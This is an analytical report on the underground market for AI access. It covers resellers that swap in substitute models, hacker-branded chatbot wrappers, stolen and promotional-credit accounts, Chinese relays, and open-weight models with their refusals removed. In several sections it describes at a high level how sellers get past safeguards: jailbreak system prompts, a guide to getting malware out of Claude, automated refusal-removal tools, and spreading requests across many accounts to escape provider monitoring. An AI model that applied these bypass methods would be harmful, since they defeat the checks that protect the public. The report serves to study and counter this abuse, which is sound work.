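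To find out how often the method makes mistakes, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. The fingerprint wrongly flagged a genuine model in 3% of tests and missed a substitution in 5%. At a 3% error rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain 11 alarms. But a real reseller may add hidden instructions to a genuine model or change its settings. This could also alter the fingerprint, and the six test endpoints did not cover it.

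The GPT-5 results show why a match shouldn't be taken literally. Two resellers' "GPT-5" endpoints most resembled GLM-4-9B, but only loosely, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for OpenAI's own GPT-5. On competition mathematics, both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The method can only pick the closest model in its collection, so the real backend may have been a stronger model outside it, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

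A failed fingerprint test is therefore good evidence that a service does not behave like the official model. It suggests what the backend might be but does not prove it. It also can't show that the reseller meant to cheat, because the reseller may have been cheated by their own supplier.

A reseller that passes the fingerprint test may still give customers worse answers than the official service. All three resellers passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam was 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of them. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers used the real model but reduced how much it reasoned before answering, which would save money without changing the fingerprint. A reseller can also change models after the test, so the "model verification passed" badges that some sellers now put on their price lists show at most which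 model they were using on the day of the check.

Metadata, the information that comes with an answer, gives a rougher signal. The team compared how much response times varied at the resellers and at the official services, using two sets of questions for each of the 24 endpoints. In about 35% of these 48 comparisons, the reseller's times varied more than twice as much as the official service's. A service that switches between models or resends failed requests could cause this, but a busy server could too, so irregular times can justify a closer look without identifying the model.

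Substitution also distorts research on safeguards. On one set of jailbroken requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness (higher is more harmful), while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who had bought access from one of these resellers would have thought the model safer than it was. In other tests the resold models gave more harmful answers than the official ones, so researchers can't correct for substitution by adjusting every score in the same direction.

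The 45.83% figure applies to three resellers in late 2025. It is not an estimate for the other 14, or for sellers of criminal chatbots, whom the team did not test. Criminal sellers can substitute a cheaper model at least as easily, because most of them don't tell the customer which model to expect.

### An ordinary model under a hacker's label

In December 2026 the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported that dark-web sellers were passing off ordinary models as special AI for hacking (*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*). Experts it cited said customers were overpaying for normal, safe models. The finding comes from a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, which found access to these models on sale for $60 to $700.

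Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes what analysts found in the leaked source code of one service. The service used an open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. A system prompt instructed the model to pose as an AI without restrictions. The seller also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that keep changing their own code, but the analysts found that neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

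Leaked source code can be better evidence than browser code because it can include the part of the service that handles requests. But it shows the service at only one point in time, and Kommersant does not name the service, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

If the system prompt changed only the model's tone, so that it sounded unrestricted, the customer bought an ordinary model whose refusals still work. Such a product shows that people will pay for an unrestricted model, but not that anyone has defeated a safeguard.

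### How many sellers have a model of their own?

Investigators have named a backend for at least seven criminal or hacker-branded services. KawaiiGPT, the only one not described above, is a free wrapper that appeared in security companies' reports in late 2025. Ciancaglini and Sancho report in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that it relies on models from DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot AI.

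| Service | Backend | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J 6B | Its creator's own account |
| WormGPT variant (October 2024) | Mixtral | Leaked system prompt |
| WormGPT variant (February 2025) | Grok | The chatbot's answers |
| Xanthorox | Gemini, possibly among others | Google's confirmation |
| KawaiiGPT | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | Trend Micro's account of the free software |
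| Kriminal | Grok, with other models for some tasks | Browser code and the chatbot's answers |
| Unnamed service in the Russian study | A Mistral model | Leaked source code |

None of the seven appears to have trained its own model from scratch. Broader surveys of the market support this. Ciancaglini and Sancho, two of the researchers who tested Xanthorox, wrote in January 2026 that homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure were "notably absent". According to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, ThreatDown's report on AI and cybercrime found that custom-trained criminal models are rare and that most of what is on sale is jailbroken wrappers, resold access or products that don't exist. These surveys are not fully independent evidence, because the same companies investigated some of the cases in the table.

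Seven cases are too few to estimate a percentage. Even if a third of all sellers had their own models, seven sellers picked at random would all be using someone else's about 6% of the time. Investigators also didn't pick these sellers at random. They choose services that are well known and easy to join, and a rented model is easier to expose because its replies may name its maker and its provider may have records. A gang with a private model for its own members would not appear in any of these studies.

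The cost of training is a stronger reason than the count to think such models are rare. Training a competitive model from scratch would cost a seller a fortune, and he can rent or download one instead. One website using the WormGPT name claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, an average of over $20,000 each, to build an unrestricted model. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted the figure and were still looking into it.

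It is less certain that most sellers rent from mainstream providers. Ciancaglini and Sancho said sellers preferred renting because no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. That advantage may not last long, because the Russian study estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. More sellers may then switch to downloaded models with the refusals removed, though they still won't have trained those models themselves. Luciferus may already run on a downloaded model, and nobody has publicly identified the model behind MessiahGPT.

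## How do sellers keep a service running when providers update models and close accounts?

A seller who rents a model depends on a company that would probably close his account if it knew what he was doing. The company can also retrain the model, tighten a filter, retire a version or demand identification. Changes to the model and its filters hurt wrappers that rely on a jailbreak, but hardly matter to access resellers, whose customers expect ordinary refusals. Closed accounts and identity checks hurt both. Sellers mostly respond by keeping a replacement ready, such as another model or another account, so whether they stay in business depends largely on what the replacement costs.

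### When the model changes

A jailbreak exploits the behavior of a particular model. When the provider retrains that model, a wrapper's instructions can stop working for every customer at once, and the seller may find out only when customers complain. The easiest fix is to rewrite the instructions, which can be quick. The seller of one WormGPT variant appears to have changed his within days of a researcher's visit, though he did it to stop leaks rather than to repair a broken jailbreak.

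A tighter filter can block requests that the model itself would have answered. Wrappers are vulnerable to such filters because they tend to attach the same instructions to every customer's message, so a provider that recognises those instructions in one conversation can search for them in others. Anthropic has a system called Clio that looks for patterns across accounts. According to Qian's investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Clio once found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them.

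When a provider retires a model version, the seller loses the model he tested his product on. The successor usually has new training and may have new filters, so the seller has to start again with the new model or switch to another provider.

Sellers who already use several providers, as Kriminal and KawaiiGPT do, can switch more easily. *Free tokens for sale*, a 2026 study by the identity-security company Okta, reports that sellers of cheap access also use several providers. The more sophisticated ones route requests through software that connects to many providers, so a closed account disrupts their service less. Customers who never knew which model they were using may not notice a switch unless the new model is worse.

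This gives the seller an advantage. A provider can fix only its own models, while a seller needs just one suitable model from anyone.

### Trim's fallbacks

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a criminal who calls himself Trim on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. Trim had alternatives to Claude in mind from the start. In March 2026 he posted a free guide to getting malware out of Claude Opus, explaining that he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust. For cases where Claude still refused, he recommended Chinese models from the Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families. His last resort was a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed, running on a rented server at $3 an hour, where its developer could not control it.

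On June 21 he returned with AI Pentest Checker, a service that scans websites for security weaknesses. It combines 14 conventional scanning tools with Claude Opus 4.8, which works on the most serious findings, and GLM-5, which writes reports on how to exploit them. If Anthropic blocked his use of Claude, the scanners and GLM-5 would presumably still run.

Maor describes the result as a commercially deployed platform, but there is little evidence of a business. Maor reports no sales, and Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners to help him make money.

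Trim's March post also told readers where to buy a Claude API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account, for $4. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that Trim said he had bought one and built his tools around it. At that price, replacing a key after its account is closed costs little, but neither Maor nor the magazine reports how long such a key lasts.

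The open-weight fallback costs more. A server at $3 an hour costs about $2,160 a month if it runs all the time. If one server could handle all 200 light users in the earlier example of a small seller, it would replace a $600 model bill and cut the monthly profit from $6,130 to about $4,570. The seller with 20 users took in only $700, so he would lose money and would do better paying by the token for a copy that someone else hosts.

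### Millions of closed accounts

Providers close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. An earlier edition of the same page gave 1.45 million for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold increase could reflect more fraudulent registrations, better detection or more users. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many of the accounts belonged to sellers.

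Yuan (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a short history of Claude bans for Chinese readers, reports 398,000 appeals for the same six months, about 3.5% of the closures. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its decisions. The low number of appeals is consistent with sellers using pools of throwaway accounts, since they have no reason to appeal, but many ordinary users may have thought appealing was pointless.

Some accounts last much longer than others. Yuan describes a new account that Anthropic closed within a minute and another that worked for more than a year, until the company's system classified its owner as under 18.

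Some customers who break the rules keep their accounts long enough to spend a lot. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Yuan puts total revenue for that period at about $33 billion, so these customers would have spent $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The estimate covers customers who broke any rule, including those who never used a reseller, so the headline of Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) goes too far in attributing up to $2.3 billion to buyers of grey-market access. Anthropic also told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so closing these accounts costs both the company and the sellers money.

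### Poison Claude and the price of an account

Poison Claude sells access to ordinary Claude models, including Opus 4.8, at 5% to 15% of the official price per token, and also offers flat monthly plans. The operators explain on their website that they can charge so little because they collect accounts that come with promotional credit, pool them and send each customer's request through one of them. They give the example of Amazon, whose cloud business rents out models from Anthropic and others. In July 2026 Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 of credit and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta thinks the operators probably rely on fraudulent registrations.

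A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 registered users, 872 of them labelled "active". It would be unusual for 99% of customers to use a service regularly, so the label may only mean that an account is open, in which case the number of regular customers could be much smaller.

The operators' profit depends on the price of a new account. Suppose an account comes with $100 of credit and customers use all of it. At Poison Claude's rates, they pay the operators $5 to $15. The tokens cost the operators nothing, so their main expense is the account, and a check that adds more than customers pay to the cost of each account removes the profit. Faster detection also reduces what the operators earn, to only $2.50 to $7.50 if Amazon closes the account when half the credit is left.

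The operators also need many accounts. If each of the 872 active users consumed $100 worth of tokens a month, which is a guess, the operators would use up 872 accounts and take in between $4,360 and $13,080 a month.

But the operators can raise their prices. If each account cost them $20, they would break even at 20% of the official price, and customers would still save 80%. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% across the grey market, so buyers evidently accept prices of up to 30% of the official rate. The discount would disappear only if an account cost as much as the credit it carries.

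Some credits are also far larger than Amazon's. The table applies Poison Claude's rates to several offers that Okta and Qian mention, assuming that customers use all the credit.

| Source of credit | Value at official prices | Income at 5–15% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new API account | $5 | $0.25–0.75 |
| Amazon, new cloud account | $100 | $5–15 |
| Amazon, new account with tasks completed | $200 | $10–30 |
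| Anthropic, startup grant | $25,000–100,000 | $1,250–15,000 |
| Google, startup grant | Up to $350,000 | Up to $17,500–52,500 |

A check that cost the seller $30 per account would make reselling $5 credits unprofitable, but would make almost no difference to someone with a startup grant. Companies have to apply for these grants, so careful review of the applications matters more than a check at registration. Ecomagent, another cheap reseller that Okta examined, had fewer than 1,000 users and claims to use startup credit. Its documentation includes a sample answer with a label typical of Google's cloud service, but no such label appeared when Okta tested the service. Ecomagent may have changed suppliers, or the sample may never have come from its usual supplier.

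Automation makes small credits worth collecting. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts from 251 internet addresses to register with an AI video company that offered a free trial. The study dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, which would be about 93 a day. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), Okta's summary of the research, places them within one month of 2026, or roughly 3,500 a day. Okta has not explained the difference, and only the higher rate would suggest an intense campaign.

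Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential tied to the user's device, because automated systems can't create or share passkeys in bulk. It has not yet seen passkeys in any of the registration fraud it tracks, but fraudsters have little reason to use them while so many services let them register without one. Okta, which sells login systems that support passkeys, acknowledges that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

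### Stolen accounts and keys

Some resellers sell access that a victim pays for. Criminals spread malware that copies login details from infected computers, then sell the details in bundles and give some away as samples. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses one such sample from August 2, 2026, which came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries.

The sample included 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, and 164 of them had not expired. A session token keeps a user logged in, so anyone who copies one may be able to enter the account without a password. The researchers also found 24 working API keys for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That is only about one key for every 245 machines, but criminals keep infecting new computers, and this was a batch they were willing to give away.

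A single stolen account can be valuable to a reseller. Okta cites a software architect who received a $25,000 bill and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. An AI testing company lost $600,000 in credit through one stolen key. A reseller charging Poison Claude's prices could earn $1,250 to $3,750 from the use billed to the architect, without paying for any of it.

Hacked accounts can stop working at any moment. The victim may notice the bill, or may have set a spending limit or restricted the API key to certain internet addresses. Some AI providers now detect the abuse, log the user out and remove the payment card. One seller offered a newly created account with the AI video company for $40, arguing that the company was more likely to shut down a hacked one. He falsely said the account would become a paid membership after the trial, and the criminal site BreachForums had banned him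 for cheating customers.

Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found further sources of cheap access. Resellers use stolen credit cards, or pay for access and then have the bank reverse the payment. They also send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Stolen access also appeals to criminals because investigators who trace an attack through the AI provider's records may reach only the victim of the theft. Kirk describes this as a less obvious harm of the trade.

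### The Chinese relay market

Most resold access probably goes to people who want an ordinary model. Okta judges that Chinese-language sellers outnumber English-language criminal ones and operate on a much larger scale. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also excluded companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, are servers outside China that pass on requests and return answers. Customers pay through ordinary Chinese payment apps.

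Qian found that relays were advertised openly and that their customers included students, professors and professional programmers. In the online discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, one customer calls a relay a lifeline because Anthropic has been cracking down on people who disguise their location. Such customers want a good model at a low price, and refusals have little to do with why they use relays.

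Few sellers run the whole operation themselves. According to Qian, merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The relay operator handles the requests, and smaller resellers may find the customers. If a provider closes a relay's accounts, the merchants still have others to sell. Qian says the supply chain can set up a replacement within hours. She bases parts of her account on informal conversations and gives no timed examples, so "within hours" is a well-informed estimate.

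The software is also easy to replace. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 resellers they identified used systems built on open-source software for redistributing access to models. This software lets an operator manage many keys and automatically resends failed requests. Willison points out that the programs are legitimate products, which companies use to spread their own traffic over several accounts.

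Chinese developers call the relays' business model "one fish, three meals". The first meal is the margin on cheap access. An operator can use promotional credit or split one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because Anthropic charges subscribers much less than customers who pay by the token. The second comes from sending requests to a cheaper model or charging for more tokens than the customer needed. Some of the extra tokens are a side effect of switching accounts. Providers discount text that an account has recently sent, and the customer loses the discount when the next message goes through a different account. The third meal is the record of everything customers send and receive.

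An honest relay leaves Claude's refusals and filters in place, but resellers can supply replacement accounts to people who jailbreak Claude, as Trim's $4 key shows. A dishonest relay may substitute a model with different safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that one reseller's version of GPT-5 mini scored 0.05 for harmfulness under one jailbreak, compared with 0.01 for the official version. Both scores are very low compared with the 0.95 that the official Gemini 2.5 Flash reached under another jailbreak in the same tests.

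Resale weakens monitoring more than it weakens refusals. The provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the customer's. Qian warns that someone could also split a harmful project across several accounts so that each request looks harmless. Large operations can keep the traffic on each account low. Yuan reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

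### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to prove who they are. A user may face a check when trying to use certain features or during what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and, in some cases, a live selfie. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

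Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that the policy covers Anthropic's free and paid consumer accounts. A seller who gets Claude through Amazon or Google opens an account with that company instead, so Anthropic's consumer checks probably don't apply to him. In Poison Claude's case, stricter checks by Amazon before it gives out credit would be more useful.

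According to Qian, sellers can pass an identity check in two main ways. They can use AI to forge documents and faces, or pay agents to recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. She gives no price for a verified Claude account. Her nearest comparison is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If verified Claude accounts cost about the same, they would be too expensive for a reseller who earns $5 to $15 from each, but a reseller who splits a $200 subscription could probably afford one.

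The people who sell their faces may be harmed more than anyone else. Qian warns that buyers can reuse the material to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the person in the documents to deal with the consequences.

Identity checks can also send customers to the resellers. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying themselves with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that rules in effect since November 12, 2026 make access depend on where a user is and who owns the user's company. Some users said their accounts were closed after they showed a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. These are users' own reports, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for some of the bans.

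*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* links account suspensions to the growth of the underground trade. People in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a foreign phone number and payment card, but Claude users who take the same precautions often report losing their accounts without warning. A relay is more convenient for them because the operator has to replace any suspended account. Stricter checks can therefore raise a reseller's costs while bringing in more customers.

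### How long do services last?

The few known lifespans vary widely. WormGPT's creator closed it after about two months. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper. The true failure rate may well be higher, because the team found the resellers through published research code and would have missed any that closed before a scientist could use them.

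Outside pressure on a seller can be slow and partial. After Okta reported Poison Claude, the internet company Cloudflare placed a phishing warning in front of the service's main website. But as of July 16, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address connected with the service, which also relied on Cloudflare. Chinese relay operators risk punishment if they don't register and pass a security assessment, as Chinese law requires of AI services. Qian says most unregistered relays escape punishment but the danger increases with size, which gives operators a reason to stay small.

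When a provider closes an account, a customer's job can stop halfway. Okta warns that sudden cut-offs disrupt complex work, though neither Okta nor Qian gives figures for how often this happens. Customers evidently worry about it, because public lists rank the better-known relays by current price and by how reliably they stay online. Sellers also compete on service, and Gizmodo's *There’s a new black market just for stolen ChatGPT and Claude logins* describes Telegram sellers who offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. A guarantee from an anonymous seller is hard to enforce, but a seller who wants repeat business has some reason to honour it.

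Paying a reseller more doesn't seem to get a buyer better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints and found no clear relationship between a reseller's price and how far its accuracy fell below that of the official service, though with so few endpoints they could have missed a weak relationship.

Even a reliable service puts its customers at risk, because the operator can read everything they send and receive. A programmer may send an employer's private code, and a criminal may send evidence of a planned crime. Someone who uses a reseller to stay anonymous to Anthropic has to trust a stranger with the same information. Qian reports that Chinese developers warn one another about fraud and blackmail based on leaked conversations.

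Several developers also say that relay operators offer cheap access mainly to collect customers' conversations and sell them. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Qian found collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on a public website. This is consistent with the developers' claim but doesn't prove that relays supplied the collections. Whether operators systematically sell their records, and to whom, remains unverified.

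A relay that loses $5 on every account could still make money if it sold the conversations from each one for more than $5. To make new accounts unprofitable, a registration check would then have to cost the operator more than the credit and the conversations together could earn.

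## How do open-weight models without refusals spread?

Sellers who rent Grok or Claude can lose their accounts overnight, but this can't happen to sellers who have downloaded an unrestricted model, or to hobbyists and criminals who run one at home. Such a model is usually the work of several parties, who mostly don't know one another and don't need to. A company trains it, someone else removes the refusals, another person shrinks the file to fit an ordinary computer, and a programmer builds an application around the result.

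### From the developer to the application

A developer such as Alibaba or Meta first trains a model at great expense and publishes the weights. Most developers publish on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models. Someone then downloads the weights, modifies them to remove the refusals and uploads the result under a new name. Removing the refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

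The modified model is often too big for a home computer. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with eight billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes, more than many home graphics cards can hold. Compression shrinks the model by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on many laptops, while a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35. Compression reduces accuracy somewhat, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that compressed models remain good enough for most practical uses. The most popular format also lets a computer use its ordinary memory alongside the graphics card's, although the model then runs more slowly.

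Compression does not bring the refusals back. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

Compressing a model is not suspicious in itself. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing group of intermediaries who adapt and repackage other people's models. A community account that repackages models for the desktop program LM Studio had 16.4% of all downloads of models that were less than a year old in August 2025, more than any developer. People who compress unrestricted models do the same work, and some also compress ordinary models.

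At the end of the chain, a programmer builds something with one of these models. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, used two compressed unrestricted models that anyone could download for free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the service renamed them, apparently to hide their origin. Paid memberships to Muah.AI cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month.

### What 10a Labs counted

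10a Labs mapped this chain using repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything from 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted by type. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false alarms and kept the following:

| Type of repository | Number |
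|---|---|
| Original unrestricted models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Malicious training datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

"Original" here means that the uploader removed the refusals instead of repackaging a model that someone else had already stripped of them. Across the whole collection, 57% of the repositories derived from Western models, most often Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes this to people modifying whatever popular models they can download.

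Each original model had about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two copies.

At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. At least 1,011 accounts uploaded compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. The second made 936 and picked models by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored". The third belongs to a student whose 364 copies are a small part of more than 26,000 conversions of all kinds. The student also claims to belong to the largest account's team, so two groups may have made just over half the copies.

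Only 24% of producers also redistribute models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. It calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain, where a change at a few accounts would affect the most copies. That is true of the copies already online, but others could probably take over if the three biggest redistributors stopped, because compression software is free and Hugging Face itself offers a tool that compresses models.

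### When removal became automatic

Removing refusals became much easier in November 2025, when a free tool automated the process. It can take only a few minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) by the US public radio network NPR. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a $400 laptop is enough.

10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's original models. People published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Just under half of those who used the tool stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who retrained models.

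The tool doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals, or about 183 a month at the average rate. That leaves about 155 a month from other or unidentified methods, still well above the earlier 89 a month. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because nothing indicates how a fifth of all originals were made. But the numbers had been growing long before the tool appeared. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including compressed copies.

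### What people build with the models

10a Labs searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for applications involving unrestricted models. Among 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 projects that use an unrestricted model, recommend one or select one by default. Chatbots made up 37% of these projects, and security tools and document-processing software made up 16% each.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began several months before the removal tool appeared, so a surge in new models can't have caused it. 10a Labs points to Ollama, a program that downloads models from its own catalogue and runs them on the user's computer. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. About 30% of the applications use one family of models, mainly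 because it is in Ollama's catalogue. The family's creator also made the model that Venice.ai commissioned.

This suggests that programmers use whichever unrestricted model is easiest to install. The timing alone doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth, since AI coding assistants were also making every kind of application easier to write during those months.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous". It had no category for harmless software, so even a program for summarising documents would have been classed as ambiguous.

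No human checked the classifier's judgements, and even a modest error rate would change the estimate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in ten non-malicious applications and missed no malicious ones, the true share would be about 17%. If it missed many malicious projects because their descriptions were bland, the true share would be higher than 25%. Dramatic descriptions can also mislead the classifier, because someone can call a simple chatbot a "malware generator" even if it can't write working malware.

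*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports a much lower figure, based on human review. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) to be malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling and none for hacking. The gap between 6% and 25% therefore reflects different definitions and dates, and possibly classification errors.

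Neither percentage measures how much people use these applications. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again.

### Why the totals differ

Three counts of unrestricted models on Hugging Face seem to disagree badly:

| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Every repository judged uncensored, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
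| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, with compressed copies counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models with one of five words in their names, with duplicates merged | 6,644 models from 15,865 uploads |

Most of the gap between the first two comes from compressed copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes 8,647 of them, about 75% of its total. Without them, 2,951 models remain, fewer than the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found eight months later.

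The first two studies also identified uncensored models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 17,104 models and traced which models and training data each one came from. A program then labeled each model using this information and the model's description. If someone had trained a model on a dataset known to be full of harmful answers, for example, the program would probably label it uncensored even if the description did not mention this. The method can find models that a keyword search would misclassify. It also counts ordinary models that never had many refusals as uncensored, such as the first Mistral 7B and GPT-J, the model behind the original WormGPT.

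ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) describes a simpler method. The company searched all of Hugging Face's public listings for names containing any of five words, including "uncensored" and "unfiltered", then merged repeated uploads of the same model. It didn't test the models, so its count can include models labelled "uncensored" that still refuse many requests, and miss unrestricted models whose names contain none of the five words.

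ThreatDown's count of 15,865 uploads fits fairly well with the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found four months earlier. Uploads ran at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, and four more months at that pace would bring 10a Labs' total to between 15,900 and 16,700. The two searches used different methods, so the match is partly luck.

The rise from 3,471 originals to 6,644 distinct models is harder to explain. At 338 a month, new originals would add only about 1,350 in four months. Publishing may have sped up further, since SecureWorld says ThreatDown's full report found that the rate roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. ThreatDown may also have counted some copies as separate models because their names differed too much to match.

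### Why downloads are not users

ThreatDown's count of 22 million downloads covers the 30 days to July 4, 2026, and comes from Hugging Face's counter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the servers that host the model files, including requests from software, so the count does not measure how many people downloaded the models. A company's automated test that fetches a model every hour adds 720 downloads a month, even if no one reads the model's output. One person who rents a new computer each day and installs the same model on it adds 30.

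A repository may contain many files, so Hugging Face counts requests only for certain ones to avoid counting one model several times, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Compressed models are a partial exception. The server counts each compressed file directly, according to an answer to *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* on the company's forum. A repository often offers the same model at several levels of compression, so a person who downloads all of it may be counted as several downloads.

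Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They also found that old automated software keeps downloading models that hardly anybody uses. ThreatDown had only the public download counter, so it could not correct for repeated downloads in the same way.

Download counts can also understate the number of users. A company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, and Hugging Face's counter misses copies that people get from Ollama's catalogue or a friend's memory stick. The number of users could therefore be higher or lower than the 22 million downloads.

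The download counts are still useful for comparison. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's ordinary Qwen models in February 2026. ThreatDown's total, from a different month, is about a seventh of that, so unrestricted models account for a small but not negligible part of open-weight downloads.

Older download figures should be read with more caution. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which makes about 179 million in total. Seven ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these, or 40%. Many people who downloaded those seven were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

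### How hard is it to remove every copy?

Suppose *n* copies of a model are online and each has the same probability *p* of being taken down. If the removals are independent, the probability that all the copies are taken down is *p*ⁿ, and the probability that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to four cases. A typical original and its compressed versions total about three copies. The prolific producer's models have about ten copies each, including the original. Venice.ai's commissioned model has 74, the original plus the 73 repackaged versions that 10a Labs found.

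| Chance of removing each copy | 1 copy | 3 copies | 10 copies | 74 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% survive | 87.5% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 52% |

Moderators who catch 90% of copies would still usually miss at least one copy of a model that has ten. To reduce the chance of missing any to below 5%, they would have to catch each copy with a probability of about 99.5%.

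Real copies are not independent, though, because many are on the same platform, often under the same account, so one decision can remove many at once. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, including 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many of the 936 models are still available.

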